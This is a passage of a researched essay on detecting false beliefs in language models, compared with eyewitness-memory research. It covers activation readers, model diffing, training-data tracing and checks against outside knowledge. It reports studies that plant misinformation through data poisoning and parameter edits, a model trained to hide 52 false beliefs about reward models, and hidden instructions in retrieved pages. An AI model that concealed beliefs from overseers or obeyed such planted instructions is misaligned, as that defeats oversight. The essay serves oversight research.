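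Bauer and colleagues also reduced invented answers by asking the reader each question ten times and keeping an answer only if it came up at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it meant discarding four fifths of the items. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement across 20 answers best predicted whether a free-text answer was right.

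Checking whether a reader's answers agree can filter out random guesses, but not a guess the reader makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked a reader which number a model was about to produce, the reader answered "10" for several unrelated arithmetic problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. A reader that has learned a date for the Wenlow Bridge could repeat that date just as consistently.

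### Descriptions that no question prompts

A reader that is asked a question can guess at the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The researchers argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to direct questions.

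The suggestion enters before this training begins, when the describer learns from examples in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, guesses what a model might be "thinking" as it reads a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a small model to test how much those guesses matter. When Claude added praise of ancient Carthage to its guesses, later training removed almost all of it, because it didn't help rebuild activations. But when Claude made its guesses deliberately false, the trained system rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one (explaining 68% of the variation between them, against 70%), even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. Even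 in the normal system, only 7.6% of statements were plausible. For Anthropic's describer of Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of those about specific details, such as the year a bridge opened.

These descriptions contain information about the source text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four describers that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their claims, but a second model that saw only a description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. As a control, Lek and colleagues swapped in the description of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". If the right description leads to better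 answers than the swapped one, the right description contains information specific to its text.

A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows the description captured something the model uses, but a description that gave a false date could pass the same test.

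A reader made by copying the target may share the target's blind spots. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that a reader trained on top of a model with a hidden word rarely recovered that word, and *Activation oracles significantly underperform* found that a reader made from a model with an unusual behaviour rarely identified the behaviour. An independent reader, however, may bring in facts of its own. The safest test uses a reader that can't know the answer, much as police try to have line-ups run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect.

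### Answers that leak through the test data

A tool can also get good results without reading anything from the model if the test reveals the answers. This has been a serious problem for hallucination detectors, which try to flag false or unsupported statements in a model's output. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six sets of test questions. In four of those sets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one.

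One control score compares only the wording of the answers and never uses a model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used dataset. An activation-based detector with a similar score on HaluEval may only be recognising how false answers tend to be phrased. Across the four datasets whose wording leaks which answers are false, the wording score accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' results.

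In the other two sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models had written their answers freely, and the wording score was no better than chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that used no labels stayed near chance.

The 0.91 result is the best evidence here that activations contain a usable signal. But the HaluBench labels came from a language model acting as a judge, so the probes may have partly learned what that judge tends to reject. Checking a sample of the labels against outside evidence would help settle this.

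Leaks can be subtler than an answer in the prompt. The type of task, for example, can help predict the label. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested ReDeEP, a leading detector, on the full RAGTruth set, which mixes three kinds of task. For one model, human annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the responses that turned structured data into prose, but in only about half of the question-answering responses and summaries. The researchers wrote a rule that flagged all of the structured-data responses and no others. It had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 for ReDeEP. On each task separately, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

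A linear probe could identify the structured-data prompts perfectly from the activations, so a detector trained on the whole set could appear to recognise falsehood when it had learned to recognise the type of task.

Testing a detector on data from a different source removes such shortcuts. Dubanowska and colleagues trained simple probes and more complex detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where AUROCs fell to 0.48–0.55. Simple probes had scored 0.64–0.69 within individual RAGTruth tasks, so they had probably learned something about errors there, but it didn't carry over to SQuAD.

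A detector that also worked on other datasets would be relying on something more general than the quirks of one dataset, though it could still be detecting common belief rather than truth.

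## What criminal investigations have learned about protecting testimony

Police have the same difficulty with witnesses. Someone who picks a man out of a line-up may remember him from the crime, or may be responding to an officer's hint or a photograph in the newspaper. Police can't inspect the witness's memory to find out which. Over the past fifty years, psychologists have worked out ways to avoid contaminating memories and to judge how much to rely on them. DNA tests and other new evidence have exposed many mistaken identifications.

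### Mistaken witnesses among the wrongly convicted

An exoneration is an official decision that clears a convicted person after new evidence of innocence appears. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 3,646 exonerations in the United States from 1989 through 2024. It lists 147 for 2024, and in 38 of those (26%) a witness's mistaken identification had contributed to the conviction. By April 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, according to the report that Levy (2026) quotes in *April 14*, though the Registry usually finds more later.

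The share of exonerations that involve a mistaken witness depends heavily on which exonerations are counted. The older figures below come from the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*, The Week's *25 years of wrongful convictions* and the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Most Common Causes of Wrongful Death Penalty Convictions*.

| Exonerations counted | Share with a mistaken identification |
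|---|---|
| First 375 based on DNA, 1989–2020 | 69% |
| Rape of an adult, 1989–2012 | 80% |
| Homicide, 1989 to May 2017 | Nearly 25% |
| All crimes, 2024 | 26% |

DNA tests are most useful when a stranger commits a sexual assault, and in those cases the victim has often identified someone. Drug cases instead lower the share of exonerations that involve mistaken identification. In 2022, courts in Cook County, Illinois, cleared 99 people of drug crimes after the discovery that a police sergeant and other officers had been planting drugs and guns. Those cases added to the total number of exonerations, but none involved a witness who mistook one stranger for another.

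These percentages are the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a mistaken witness, not the witness error rate, which is the share of all identifications that are mistaken. Suppose witnesses identify suspects in 20,000 cases a year and courts eventually clear 40 of those suspects. The same exoneration records are consistent with an error rate of 0.2%, if those 40 were the only mistakes, and with a rate of 10%, if courts discover one mistake in 50 and there were 2,000 in total.

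Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Convicting with confidence* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) points out that no database records how many arrests or trials rely on eyewitnesses, or how many of those witnesses are wrong. The Registry's figures also leave out mistakes that never led to a conviction. According to its guide *Interpreting Registry Data*, the Registry's staff record a feature of a case only when they have positive evidence of it, so many of its totals are undercounts.

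The records are much better at showing how individual mistakes came about.

### A victim who became certain

One of these mistakes put Uriah Courtney in prison. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), written for American judges, describes how a stranger dragged a 16-year-old student into roadside bushes and sexually assaulted her. She punched him and got away, and a passer-by in a car saw his face. Police later showed both witnesses six photographs. The victim said Courtney's was "most similar" to the attacker but she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60%.

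By the trial, she was sure and said she would never forget what he looked like. The passer-by was also sure. The court sentenced Courtney to life in prison. Eight years later, new DNA tests on the victim's clothing excluded Courtney and pointed to a man who lived near the scene. Courtney went free in 2013.

Nothing had happened between the photographs and the trial that could have improved the victim's memory of her attacker. Only her confidence had changed.

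Both witnesses had described a white man in his mid-twenties with brown hair and a goatee. Only two of the other five men in the photographs had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. A witness who remembered only the facial hair and guessed would have picked Courtney at least one time in three, instead of one in six in a fair line-up. Two such witnesses would both have picked him at least one time in nine, instead of one in 36. So the two witnesses' agreement was much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

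### What the justice system can control

In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the influences on a witness into two groups. Estimator variables include the light, the distance, the witness's stress and whether the culprit was of another race. Courts can only estimate their effects afterwards. System variables are those the justice system controls, such as who runs a line-up, what that person tells the witness and which other faces appear in it. The Association for Psychological Science credits this distinction with changing the field, because it directed research toward things police could do differently.

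The passer-by and Courtney were of different races, which was an estimator variable. The goatees were a system variable, and so was the fact that the officer who showed the photographs knew which man was the suspect.

Most estimator variables, such as lighting, affect encoding. System variables, such as the photographs police show a witness, operate later, after the memory has formed or failed to form. Police can prevent a mistake by choosing better photographs, but a court that learns the lighting was poor can only trust the witness less.

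Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, proposed four rules for line-ups. These covered the choice of fillers (the innocent people shown beside the suspect), the instructions given to the witness, blind administration (the officer running the line-up does not know who the suspect is), and recording the witness's confidence. In 2014 a committee of the US National Academies recommended much the same, and added that police should film identifications. In 2020 Wells and five other researchers extended the original list to nine. They added that police should have evidence against a suspect before holding a line-up, interview the witness first, film the procedure, avoid testing the same witness on the same suspect twice, and avoid showups (presenting a single person to the witness) whenever a line-up is possible.

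### Interviewing early, and interviewing well

An early interview records what a witness remembers before news reports, other witnesses or the police can add to it. Police can also use the witness's description of the culprit to choose fillers, the people in a lineup who are not suspects. The National Academies advise matching fillers to this description instead of to the suspect's appearance, because the description reflects what the witness stored in memory.

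Recalling an event early can make a memory more open to later suggestion. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found in 2009 that people who took a recall test just after watching a film could absorb more misinformation afterwards than people who took no test. A written record of the first account still lets investigators see what changed in later accounts.

How the interviewer asks questions also matters. Psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings again, report every detail, however trivial, and go through the events in different orders. The interviewer also avoids interrupting or asking leading questions.

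In a 1985 experiment, Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues showed students police training films of violent crimes, and experienced investigators interviewed them about two days later. Cognitive interviews produced an average of about 41 correct details and 7 incorrect ones, compared with about 29 and 6 for standard interviews. Memon, Meissner and Fraser pooled 25 years of such research in 2010 and also found a large increase in correct details (1.20 standard deviations) and a small one in incorrect details (0.24).

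The cognitive interview is therefore a good remedy for recall failure, as thinking before answering can be for a language model, but it doesn't make each detail much more trustworthy. In the 1985 experiment, about 15% of the details from cognitive interviews were wrong, compared with 17% from standard interviews, and the investigator had no sign of which ones were wrong.

The same experiment tested hypnosis, which seemed to work nearly as well, producing about 38 correct details and 6 incorrect ones. But Steblay and Bothwell reviewed later studies in 1994 and found that hypnosis did not reliably improve accuracy and that false memories were more common under it.

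A Texas murder case shows what can happen when investigators use hypnosis. The American Psychological Association (2026) described it in a brief asking the US Supreme Court to hear the appeal of Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death. In January 1998, Jill Barganier saw two men get out of a car in her neighbour's driveway, and later that morning police found the neighbour murdered. Barganier described both men as white with long hair, and picked the driver out of two sets of photographs. The driver later confessed to the shooting.

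Six days after the murder, a patrol officer who had never hypnotised anyone hypnotised the witness to help her identify the passenger. Flores was already the leading suspect. The officer told her to imagine a documentary of that morning in which she could zoom in on faces. She said again that the passenger's hair was long and dark, but the officer still asked whether it was "neatly cut" or "trimmed". At the end of the session, the officer told her she might remember more later.

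She then made a picture of a white man with shoulder-length hair. Police showed her six photographs of Hispanic men with very short or shaved hair, including Flores, and she recognised none of them. But about 13 months later, after seeing at least one news report with his picture, she identified Flores in court.

Nobody has proved that she was wrong, and the hypnosis may not have influenced her identification. But it gave police no new description matching Flores, and it exposed her to questions that pointed to him. She also saw his face later, which is a simpler explanation for why she eventually found him familiar.

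### Keeping the police out of the answer

Photo arrays in the United States usually have six faces. Fair fillers all fit the witness's description, so a witness with only a vague memory can't find the suspect by elimination. Fillers also reveal guessing, because police know immediately that a witness who picks one is wrong. If the witness instead picks an innocent suspect, the choice doesn't reveal the mistake.

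Neutral instructions tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the line-up. In 1981 Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed them a line-up. When the vandal was absent, 78% of students picked someone if the instructions implied he was there, compared with 33% if the instructions were neutral and included an explicit option to choose nobody. The neutral instructions did not reduce correct identifications when the vandal was present, though some later research has found a small loss.

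Blind administration means the officer running the line-up doesn't know which person is the suspect. The officer then can't hint at the suspect's photograph by leaning forward or, perhaps more importantly, congratulate the witness on choosing it. Wells and Bradfield tested how such congratulations affect witnesses in 1998. They showed people a security video of a gunman, followed by photographs that did not include him, and everyone mistakenly identified someone. People who were then told they had identified the suspect later remembered being more certain when they chose, and even having had a better view of the gunman, than people who were told nothing.

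A blind officer prevents that feedback only during the line-up. The witness can still get it the next day from a detective, a prosecutor or news of an arrest, so police should record the witness's confidence before anyone says anything.

Advice on line-ups has also changed as the evidence improved. In 2001 most experts favoured showing faces one at a time, so that witnesses wouldn't just choose the closest match. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* reports that experts are now divided, partly because older experiments used statistics that researchers no longer accept. A recent comparison found that showing all the photographs together, the usual American method, was significantly more reliable than Britain's one-at-a-time videos.

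### Recording the first answer

A statement of confidence taken immediately would have preserved the 60% in Courtney's case, whatever happened later. A video preserves more, including the witness's exact words, hesitations and any hints from the officer. Both records guard against errors in the witness's later account of the first identification, like those in Wells and Bradfield's experiment, but they don't improve the memory itself.

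Such records are scarce in the cases where they would be most useful. Garrett examined the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States, 190 of which involved mistaken identifications. Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of those, and police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four.

American police still don't routinely write down a witness's confidence, despite the 2014 recommendation, and no British guidance calls for it. Indiana passed its first law on identifications in 2025. According to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*, the law requires neutral instructions and fillers that match the description, and covers the witness's confidence.

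### Testing memory only once

Testing a witness's memory with a line-up also changes that memory. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) explains that witnesses leave a line-up with a memory of every face in it, including the suspect's. If they see the suspect again, the face will seem familiar whether or not they saw it at the crime, and they may not realise where the familiarity came from. This is a source error, like those in the experiments on misled witnesses.

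Using new fillers in a repeat line-up makes the problem worse, because the suspect is then the only person who appeared both times. Identifying the defendant at trial is also a second test, and a poor one, since the witness can tell whom to choose from where the defendant sits. Wixted told Criminal Legal News for *Ending Eyewitness Memory Contamination* that nobody has a way to decontaminate a memory. Repeating a line-up under better conditions therefore can't undo the effects of a bad first one.

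The rule also gives more weight to a first answer of "none of them", which lawyers tend to treat as uninformative because a witness can forget. The American Psychological Association argues that recognising a face depends on whether it seems familiar, not on a search through memory that might succeed on a second attempt. A witness is unlikely to find a culprit's face unfamiliar soon after the crime and then correctly recognise it a year later. On that argument, Barganier's failure to recognise Flores in the photographs is evidence in Flores's favour, and her identification of him in court adds little against him.

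Still, a non-identification isn't always strong evidence of innocence. A witness may recognise nobody because they never got a good look, their memory has faded, or the photograph is an old one from before the man grew a beard. The witness's description and the viewing conditions help to distinguish these cases, which is another reason to record them early.

### How much confidence is worth

Most psychologists now agree that a witness's confidence in the first identification is related to its accuracy, though they used to think the two had little to do with each other. In *New Insights on Expert Opinion About Eyewitness Memory Research*, Travis Seale-Carlisle and colleagues surveyed 76 scientists. BBC Science Focus reports that 90% agreed that confidence can provide information about accuracy if police follow best practice and ask immediately. This is a cautious claim, and the dispute is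 about how much stronger it should be.

Wixted and Wells made the strongest case in 2017 that a witness's confidence can indicate accuracy. They pooled experiments that used fair line-ups and found that suspects whom witnesses identified with high confidence were guilty about 97% of the time. Low-confidence identifications were much less accurate. Wixted and Wells limited the claim about high confidence to "pristine" conditions, in which the fillers don't make the suspect stand out, the instructions are neutral, the officer doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately.

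UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts* describes a study of 348 photo line-ups that Houston police ran in real cases in 2013. The witnesses were strangers to the suspects, and the officers, who didn't know which person was the suspect, recorded each witness's confidence as high, medium or low. More confident identifications appeared to be more accurate. Unlike in an experiment, though, the researchers didn't know who was guilty, so they estimated accuracy from how often witnesses picked suspects and fillers.

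The 97% figure also assumes that the culprit is in half of all line-ups, which gives about 32 correct high-confidence identifications for each wrong one. If the culprit is in only one line-up in five, and witnesses behave as before, the ratio falls to 8 to 1, or 89%. The 2020 recommendations therefore tell police to gather evidence against a suspect before holding a line-up, though you can't tell from a witness's confidence whether they did.

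Some witnesses are also worse judges of their own memory than others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people with poor face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in wrong identifications, and confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy in people aged 40 or over. Choosing within a few seconds is another sign of accuracy. Combining speed, confidence and face-recognition ability predicts accuracy better than confidence alone.

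A witness's memory can also be contaminated before the first line-up. By July 2019, the Registry had recorded 703 exonerations with mistaken identifications, and in 321 of them (46%) the person became a suspect because of a witness's memory. A witness might have noticed someone in the street or thought someone resembled the description. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper and then confidently picks the same man from a line-up. Even if the police follow every rule, that line-up is not the first test of the clerk's memory.

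Both sides also appeal to the exonerations. Of the 161 trials Garrett studied, 64 (40%) involved a witness who had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 34 (21%), a witness testified to having been unsure at first, and in 15 (9%), a witness had reported never seeing the culprit's face. In total, 91 trials (57%) involved at least one of these problems. Wixted has argued that the witnesses in these 91 cases were not confident at first, which would mean that their initial lack of confidence was a useful warning.

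Berkowitz and colleagues object that this leaves 70 trials with no information about the first identification. The lawyers may have raised only the most obvious problems, such as a witness first picking a filler, because they had to explain those to the jury. They would have had nothing to explain if the witness had been confident from the beginning.

Wixted's larger 2025 analysis covered over 900 exonerations. BBC Science Focus reports that the researchers found accounts of the first identification in 208, of which 18 (9%) were confident mistakes. This shows that confident first mistakes do happen, but it is also decent evidence that initial doubt is common among witnesses who later help to convict an innocent person. However, more than two thirds of the cases have no such account, and the objection about which details get into the record applies to the 208 that do.

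Even with complete records, the 9% figure would be the share of mistaken witnesses who were confident. A jury needs to know the share of confident witnesses who are mistaken, which exoneration counts can't provide because they leave out the witnesses who were right.

The two sides disagree less about practice than they appear to. Loftus and Garrett, who helped write the 2020 criticism, joined Wixted and Wells the next year in recommending that police test a witness only once. Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues also agreed in *Eyewitness suspect identification* (2025) that a more nuanced view should replace the older dismissal of confidence. I think the evidence supports always treating low initial confidence as a reason for doubt, and treating high initial confidence as good evidence only if investigators can show that nothing had already contaminated the memory.

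### When the witness never saw the face

Neutral instructions, fair fillers and officers who don't know who the suspect is keep investigators' beliefs from influencing an identification. Testing a witness only once avoids identifications influenced by an earlier test. Confidence statements and videos preserve what the witness first reported, which helps a court judge the identification, but they can't correct an unfair line-up such as Courtney's, in which too few of the photographs showed goatees.

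An early, careful interview recovers the most information, but it can't recover a face the witness never saw, as in the 15 trials where a witness had reported never seeing the culprit's face. If such a witness guesses in a fair six-person line-up, they still have a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect. At best, the safeguards lead the witness to pick nobody, and the police then look for other evidence.

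## Safeguards for models whose record may be wrong

Developers choose a model's training data, so they can act before a false record forms. Later, an overseer can compare the model with earlier copies, trace its answers to training documents, and check those answers against outside evidence. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards, though mostly on errors they planted themselves.

### Choosing and recording what a model reads

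A small amount of false text can change a model's answers. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that was 0.001% medical misinformation. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that harmful answers to questions designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. About 27% of the medical concepts in the training data came from unmoderated web sources.

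Developers can keep a whole subject out of a model by filtering its training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. There is much less evidence that filtering works for errors. A filter can recognise a document about biology from its vocabulary, but a page that gives 1937 for the Wenlow Bridge looks like a page that gives 1934. The filter would need a better source to check each date against, or a rule that drops every page from unreliable sources. A strict rule would also drop many local papers and parish newsletters, which may be the only record of a small bridge.

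A provenance record lists where each training document came from, when the developer collected it and, ideally, which earlier document it copied. It can't correct a wrong date, but it can show that a dozen websites giving the date as 1937 all copied it from one local paper. The developer could then keep one copy instead of twelve. This should help, because Tong and colleagues found that repetition alone pushes a model toward an answer, but they didn't test removing the copies.

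The record is for people to use. Adding it to the training text as a label might have little effect, since Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed plausible falsehoods even from documents labeled as false.

A false fact can also enter a model without appearing in any training document. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting incorrect medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's parameters, without harming its performance on other medical tasks. A record of the training text would not show this change. A developer who had kept a copy of the original parameters could see at once that somebody had changed them, but not what the change meant.

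### Comparing a model with an earlier copy

A saved copy of a model preserves its record as of the day it was saved, and an overseer can put new questions to it later. If the saved copy gives 1934 as the date of an event and the current model gives 1937, later training changed the answer. The difference doesn't show which date is right, because that training may have corrected a mistake or introduced one.

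This works only if the overseer knows which question to ask. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that doesn't require a question. The researchers fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to both copies and recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They subtracted the earlier copy's activations from the later copy's and averaged the differences at each position. For a model fine-tuned on false documents about baking, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to food. When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

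Their explanation is overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model improved its predictions by favoring that subject whatever the input.

They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both copies. It identified the broad subject or aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results described specific details well for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. So the method usually shows that somebody trained a model on baking documents, but only sometimes shows what those documents claimed. The overseer would still have to find out which claims were false.

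The traces also depend on narrow training. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces a lot, and the agents generally failed when the numbers were equal. In some models the extra text also weakened the false belief, so there was less to find. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two copies' outputs instead of their activations. At each point in a text, both copies score every token for how likely it is to come next. The researchers listed the 100 or so tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning at each point, then counted how often each token made the list. A model trained on cake documents may raise the score of "cake" slightly even in places where it would never write the word. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation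 method at every level of dilution, including a mix with two ordinary documents for each one from the fine-tuning set.

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs and then trained to hide them. The beliefs were about reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". Running the comparison on Spanish text exposed another belief, about colour words.

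That is a good result for a search that began without knowing what to look for. But the researchers could match tokens to their list of beliefs. An overseer who sees only "chocolate" learns that something about chocolate changed, but not whether the new information is true.

Overseers can sometimes compare two models without examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model's descriptions of how two models behave differently were about as useful as a method based on internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends one internal method to models with different architectures, which could help an overseer who has no earlier copy of a model but has another developer's model.

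None of this can expose an error that was there from the start. If both copies store 1937, the date cancels out when the internal methods subtract one copy from the other, and both copies answer 1937 when asked. The overseer could use a copy saved partway through pretraining, but before the model learned 1937 it may have had no date for the bridge. The comparison would then show when the model learned the date, but not whether the date is wrong.

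If nobody saved a copy, the activations may still give a rough idea of when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model in six stages, each about different people under invented names. A probe could distinguish people in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. After 30 more passes of fine-tuning on all the data mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

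Such a probe might help identify facts that a model learned late. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated an early training stage at the end of training, the people described in that stage looked like the newest ones. A true date repeated late in training could therefore look like a late addition.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

An error present from the start may still have a source in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, for text that matches a model's output. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

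The system uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, so it can find a phrase without scanning the whole text. Starting from each word in an answer, it looks up the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the data. It drops runs contained in longer ones, keeps those that are longest and made of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo generated the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user could open a training document containing the same words and follow a link to the original web page.

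Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer. Finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact is a harder problem, which *TRAK* (2023) calls fact tracing. Some methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

Verbatim matching can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* shows the system's results for an answer about Celine Dion, in which a sentence about winning the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest splits into two separate matches. The two halves may come from different documents, neither of which would support the whole sentence. Similarly, "opened in 1937" probably appears on pages about dozens of other bridges.

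Matching can also miss the real source. A model could learn the date from a page saying that the mayor cut the ribbon in 1937, even if its answer shares no phrase with that page. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in computer code. Each renamed variable broke a match. On longer passages, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

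The system also needs the complete training data, which many developers keep private. When the data is available, tracing is most useful for counting sources. If every page about the Wenlow Bridge leads back to one local paper, the overseer knows the evidence is thin and can check where the paper got its date.

### Checking the answer against outside evidence

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't depend on the model's internals. They compared medical answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. According to figures from Artsi and colleagues, about one flag in five was a false alarm.

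The false-alarm figure depends on how common harmful answers are. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the check must have flagged just over a fifth of the harmless ones. If a hospital used it where only one answer in 100 is harmful, it would still catch 92% of the harmful answers, but about 96% of its flags would be false alarms. A check like this is better for choosing answers for a person to review than for blocking them automatically.

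Medicine suits this approach because the databases already exist, but they may not be independent of the model. Biomedical knowledge graphs draw on published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether fake papers written by a language model could corrupt one. If the model and the graph both relied on the same false paper, the graph would confirm the error.

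Another option is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which reviewers preferred diagnostic codes chosen by GPT-4 with retrieval over those assigned by healthcare providers. Retrieval also lets a system decline to answer when it finds nothing relevant. But *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that retrieved pages need provenance checks, partly because they can contain hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. And a web search for the Wenlow Bridge would mostly return the dozen websites that gave the model the wrong date.

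Some methods called "verification" use no outside evidence. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer and then checks each of its own claims. Artsi and colleagues report that on questions asking for lists, this raised the share of correct items from 17% to 36% and cut the average number of wrong ones from 2.95 to 0.68. The method can remove guesses that the model doesn't repeat when it checks them, but it would not remove 1937, because the model gives that answer every time.

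### What a second opinion is worth

An overseer who can't find outside evidence might ask several models instead. How much this helps depends on whether they make their mistakes independently.

Three models that are each right 86% of the time about a fact with two possible values behave like the three records in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

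0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.947

Now suppose all three learned from the documents in that example, which are right 90% of the time, and each stores them with 95% fidelity. The chance that at least two of them copy the documents correctly is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993. The majority is right if the documents are right and most of the models copy them, or if the documents are wrong and most of the models garble them:

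0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.894

| How often the answer is right | Independent errors | Shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 86% | 86% |
| Majority of three | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Three models, when all agree | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| Majority of a very large number | Almost 100% | 90% |

The third row matters most to an overseer because unanimous agreement is so persuasive. When all the models agree, the chance of an error is about 1 in 230 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share documents.

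*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of the result in the last row. As a group of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that what the voters share makes each one more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that limit is the 10% chance that the documents are wrong.

Real models fall well short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation *r* gives the number of independent voters they are worth:

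*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On one dataset, the models' majority vote scored 77.7%, below the best single model's 84.2%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so some answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected.

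Questions with clearer answers show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so a second model's opinion may add less as models improve. The paper also reports that a model acting as a judge marks other models' wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, which is a reason to avoid using a model to label a probe's test set.

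In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote therefore often discarded a correct answer, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

One independent source can do more than any number of models that share documents. Suppose a county archive is right 90% of the time and took nothing from the local paper. If it agrees with the model, the answer they share is right with probability

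(0.86 × 0.9) / (0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1) = 0.98

If they disagree, the archive is right only 59% of the time, so the overseer needs a third source.

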